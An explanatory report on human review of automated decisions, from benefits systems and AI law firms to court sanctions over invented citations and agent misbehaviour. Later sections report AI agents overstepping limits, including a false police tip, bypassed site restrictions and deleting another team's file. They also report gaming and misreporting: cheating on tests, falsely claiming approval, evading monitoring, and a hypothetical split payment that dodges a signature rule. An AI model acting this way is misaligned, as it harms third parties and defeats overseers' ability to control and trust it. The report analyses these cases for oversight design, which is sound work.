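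After a client uploads invoices and contracts, Garfield can write a letter demanding payment, draft the claim and apply for a default judgment if the debtor doesn't respond, according to Computer Weekly. The claimant or their lawyer authorises each step. The regulator stressed that Garfield is not autonomous and acts only with the client's approval, according to LegalTechTalk's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*.

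Unusually, the human in the loop here is the client. A freelancer who is owed £7,000 knows better than any lawyer whether she did the work and whether she was paid, so her approval is a good check on the facts. It is a weak check on the law because she probably can't tell whether the claim form pleads the right kind of breach. Clients who want a legal check can use Garfield through an ordinary law firm.

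Clients of Garfield Law, an AI law firm, have started more than 600 claims, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. In June 2026, the firm reported its first court victory, in which a freelancer won £7,000 from a hospitality business at Wandsworth County Court (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *First litigation win for AI law firm*). Garfield prepared the papers and instructed a barrister, who represented her at the hearing, according to The Lawyer Portal (2026). Other debtors pay before a hearing. In an example the company supplied to Legal IT Insider (*Garfield Law shares "£7k in 5 minutes" debt recovery*), a consultancy recovered about £7,000 for £7.50 in fees after sending a single letter.

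One win and a satisfied customer can't establish a success rate, and there seems to be no public count of how many of the 600 claims ended in payment or contained a mistake. The debtors don't approve the claims, and if English debtors ignore them as often as those in Los Angeles do, most errors in the papers will go unchallenged and lead to a default judgment unless someone at the court notices.

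### Who paid for the errors, and for how long

| System | What a person does | Published measure of errors | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Nothing in many cases; in others, followed the same logic trees | 85% of automatic findings and 44% of the rest reversed | Benefit claimants |
| Robodebt, online phase | Almost nothing before the debt notice | No legal basis for any debt based on averaging | Benefit recipients |
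| Cigna's PxDx | A doctor signs, reportedly after 1.2 seconds | None found | Patients |
| Taktile's alert agents | Analysts handle high-risk alerts | None found for wrongly closed alerts | Victims of the crime; the bank if a regulator finds out |
| AI arbitrator | Parties validate its account of the case; an arbitrator reviews and issues the award | None found | The party that wrongly loses |
| Garfield AI | The client authorises each step | None found | The client or the alleged debtor |

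In MiDAS, Robodebt and PxDx, the organisation that chose the process gained from the errors, at least at first. In all three, the errors mostly took or withheld money from people, who were often short of money, ill or out of work. The organisations bore some of the cost only when a lawsuit, press reports or a royal commission forced them to.

Everyone affected by MiDAS had a formal right to appeal. A claimant had 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider, and could then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts, according to a federal appeals court's 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The federal court held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining plaintiffs' claims, partly because these procedures existed and the state took the money only months or years later. Yet claimants appealed only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700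 findings, or about 7%. Examiners later reversed 70% of the findings that were not appealed, so the low number of appeals did not show that the findings were sound. A company that measures its agent's accuracy by counting complaints could be wrong by a similar margin.

Individual appeals can also succeed without correcting the rule. The agency running Robodebt lost many tribunal cases over income averaging and kept sending notices. In a better system, a lost appeal would prompt a search for every other decision made the same way.

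MiDAS ran for 18 months before claimants sued and for 22 months before the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions. Robodebt lasted more than four years, including nearly two and a half years after an official investigation cleared it. Both agencies already had the information that would have exposed the problem. A random sample of 300 of MiDAS's automatic findings would have contained about 255 that examiners later reversed, so an honest audit in the first month would almost certainly have found the problem.

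These cases can't show how often automation goes wrong. Governments don't hold royal commissions into systems that have paid benefits correctly for ten years, and a bank whose agent closes alerts well has little reason to publish the details. Vendors' announcements are biased toward successes. It is also early to call the newer systems successes, because the AI arbitrator has been available for 13 months and Garfield for about 19, and it took 18 months for anyone to sue over MiDAS.

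## What individual failures show

An incident report can show how an agent went wrong and where a reviewer might have stopped it, but it is very little evidence of how often agents go wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, for example, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The complaints are unverified, and nobody counted the sessions in which the agent followed instructions, so the 3.4% that the site rates as severe is a share of complaints, not of all tasks.

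### Invented citations over a lawyer's signature

In June 2023 a federal court in New York punished two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for research, partly because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, and their brief cited at least six decisions that don't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

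The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, summarises the ruling, in which the judge faulted the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and then for deciding to "double down" instead of correcting the record.

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had invented. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to the legal AI company Vaquill, and Williams cites more than 2,293. Between May and October it grew by about five cases a day, though some of the added cases may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

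AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a recent case that ended much like the first. The judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits, although their credibility is "in tatters".

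The lawyers in these cases already had a duty to check their filings before signing them. Opponents of review requirements can argue that this duty fails, since three years of fines and publicity have not stopped the problem. Supporters can argue that it works, because in each case the court knew whom to punish.

The database can't settle this, because it contains only failures that were discovered. Nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers delete before filing. Use of AI has also grown quickly. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With that much growth, the number of cases would probably have risen even if lawyers had become more careful.

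The fines look too small to change much by themselves. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes $200 of a lawyer's time. A lawyer whose only concern is a $1,000 fine will skip the check unless the chance of being fined is above 20%. Damage to a lawyer's reputation probably deters more than the fine. It has the least effect on people who represent themselves, who also appear in the database, because they have no law licence to lose.

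The supporters' interpretation seems right for court papers, but it is weak support for a review step inside a company. A lawyer who skips the check is held accountable because opposing counsel and the judge read the brief and look up the cases. No outsider has a reason to check when the bracket manufacturer's manager wrongly approves a price rise, so her signature makes her accountable only if an auditor later rechecks the decision.

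A proper check would have stopped the filing in *Mata*, and software could have done it. Williams describes citation checking as a defined task with adequate software, and Charlotin offers an automated checker. A law firm could set its filing software to reject any paper that cites a case the software can't find. That would catch invented cases, but Charlotin's entry for *Mata* also lists seven misrepresentations of case law, and somebody has to read the cases to find those. The fake copies of the opinions show that the check must not depend on the tool that made the mistake.

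### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for a machine's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel.

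Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and was refused. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

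The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Moffatt should have received C$20 more in damages. The ruling understates the total of the two ticket prices it lists by C$10, and it makes another C$10 error in calculating one of the reduced fares. A person wrote the decision with care and gave full reasons, but it still contained arithmetic errors that a spreadsheet could have prevented.

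Air Canada could hardly have had an employee approve each of the chatbot's replies, because customers use a chatbot to get an immediate answer. But its employees had two chances to correct the error. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the death, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying later. Then in February 2023 Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee reviewed it, admitted that it contained "misleading words" and promised to have the chatbot updated, but the airline still didn't pay. Moffatt waited another year for the ruling.

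Air Canada could most easily have caught the mistake before the chatbot went live, by asking it the fifty most common customer questions and comparing its answers with the airline's policy pages. This check could have protected later customers who asked about bereavement fares. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but the same check suits an agent that answers suppliers.

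A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, though this one is consistent with the approach of the UK's consumer regulator. The chatbot also only gave information, and Moffatt made the purchase. If an agent had paid the refund itself, the airline would have had to ask a grieving customer for the money back, and fewer companies would take that dispute to a tribunal.

### A false tip to the police

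When an AI system can act, it can submit false information to the police, as an incident in Philadelphia shows. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form. Claude filled it in as a possible witness, saying it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

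Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Most people would recognize a false lead in a murder case as destructive. The model either missed this or didn't take it into account, so the incident looks more like a misreading of a vague rule than a decision to break one. A finance director who tells an agent to avoid "unusual" payments risks a similar misreading.

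The tip did no known harm, because it landed in spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

A person who had to approve the form before the model sent it would almost certainly have rejected it. Nobody needs legal training to see that a test should not send witness statements to the police. Reviewing every step of an automated test on random websites would be very slow, but the company could have held back only the steps that send something to an outsider, or blocked government sites.

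It could also have found the tip much sooner. The log contained the whole episode from the first night, but nobody noticed it for 72 days. A program that listed each day's submitted forms would have shown an employee the police website the next morning, in time to withdraw the tip, though not to prevent it. The arrangement was a human on the loop in name only, because nobody looked at the cases a person was supposed to handle.

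Anthropic's October report also covers clearer cases of working around restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got round limits to reach data that a site charged for. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that some of this happened in the company's internal use, not only in tests. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring catches such behaviour.

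### How often agents cheat in tests

Unlike a list of incidents, a test can measure how often agents fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two Google models from the same month, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

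Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A reviewer who saw only "delete one large file" might well have approved it, so the useful reviewer would have been someone on the team using the file.

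These rates don't directly predict how often an agent will cheat on contract work. The scenarios presumably offer a tempting shortcut, which most invoices don't, so a manufacturer using GPT-6.2 Astra shouldn't expect it to cheat on eight invoices in every thousand. The differences between models are more informative. An agent that cheats in most of its runs is unfit to work alone, however well it scores on a test of legal accuracy, and a buyer who checks only accuracy would miss the cheating.

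Failure rates in real use are lower than the worst of these. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it hadn't. A company that uses a second AI as the reviewer should therefore never rely on the first to report the second's approval.

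### Misreading a rule and bending it

An agent that misreads a rule believes it has complied, so it has no reason to hide its interpretation. A clearer rule or a better model will make this mistake less common.

An agent that breaks a rule has usually understood it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks did so, and that most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models would have passed a test of whether they could interpret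 the rules.

Suppose company policy requires a second signature on any invoice above $50,000, and an agent is told to pay invoices before an early-payment discount expires. A $60,000 invoice arrives an hour before the deadline. If the agent misreads the policy and pays the invoice, the breach is obvious in the accounts. But an agent that bends the policy might record two payments of $30,000, each within the limit. A manager who reviews the payments one at a time sees nothing wrong with either and approves both. Bending therefore adds errors and also lowers the catch rate in the break-even rule.

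Agents also bend rules when doing so is most harmful. An agent has a reason to bend a rule only when the rule prevents it from finishing a task, and companies write such rules for the payments they most want to stop. Misreadings, by contrast, occur wherever the text is confusing, which may have nothing to do with the stakes.

Clearer instructions help, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that cheating on a cybersecurity test fell by about three quarters when models were told explicitly what they must not do and warned of the consequences.

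These failures may exaggerate the danger to a company that only wants its invoices checked, because much of the evidence comes from hacking exercises, where a model's whole task is to get past defences. In its September 2026 assessment of several incidents in such exercises, Anthropic thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and Zhang's coding sessions were ordinary use. In *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026), a guest article for the legal news site Legal Futures, three British academics argue that the training of general models has not prioritised keeping to rules, and ask what this means for lawyers. They describe an American lawyer, Zack Shapiro, whose Claude set-up drafts replies and contract changes for his review. Claude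 can't send them itself, so Shapiro has a chance to catch any rule-bending before they go out.

The manufacturer should not let an agent certify its own compliance. An agent that honestly misreads a rule will correctly report which documents it opened, but one that bends rules may not, so the log of opened documents should come from the file system. The payment limit should be enforced by the payment software, which can total a week's payments to one supplier and require a code that only a manager has. An agent that reinterprets its instructions still can't make a payment the software blocks, unless someone has also given it the means to change the limit.

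Records of this kind seem to be reliable so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an independent organisation that evaluates AI, includes 25 incidents in which an agent overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if someone had applied it. In one of Zhang's sessions, the agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had noted in its reasoning a moment earlier that it deleted one of them. Someone who read only the final summary would have approved the work.

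Companies have long had the same problem with their staff. An employee can also split an invoice to avoid a second signature, and asking that employee to confirm that the payment followed policy offers no protection. Accountants deal with this by having one person order the goods, another confirm delivery and a third release the money. The manufacturer can divide the work the same way among its agent, its payment software and its manager, who then has to read only the payments that the software stops.
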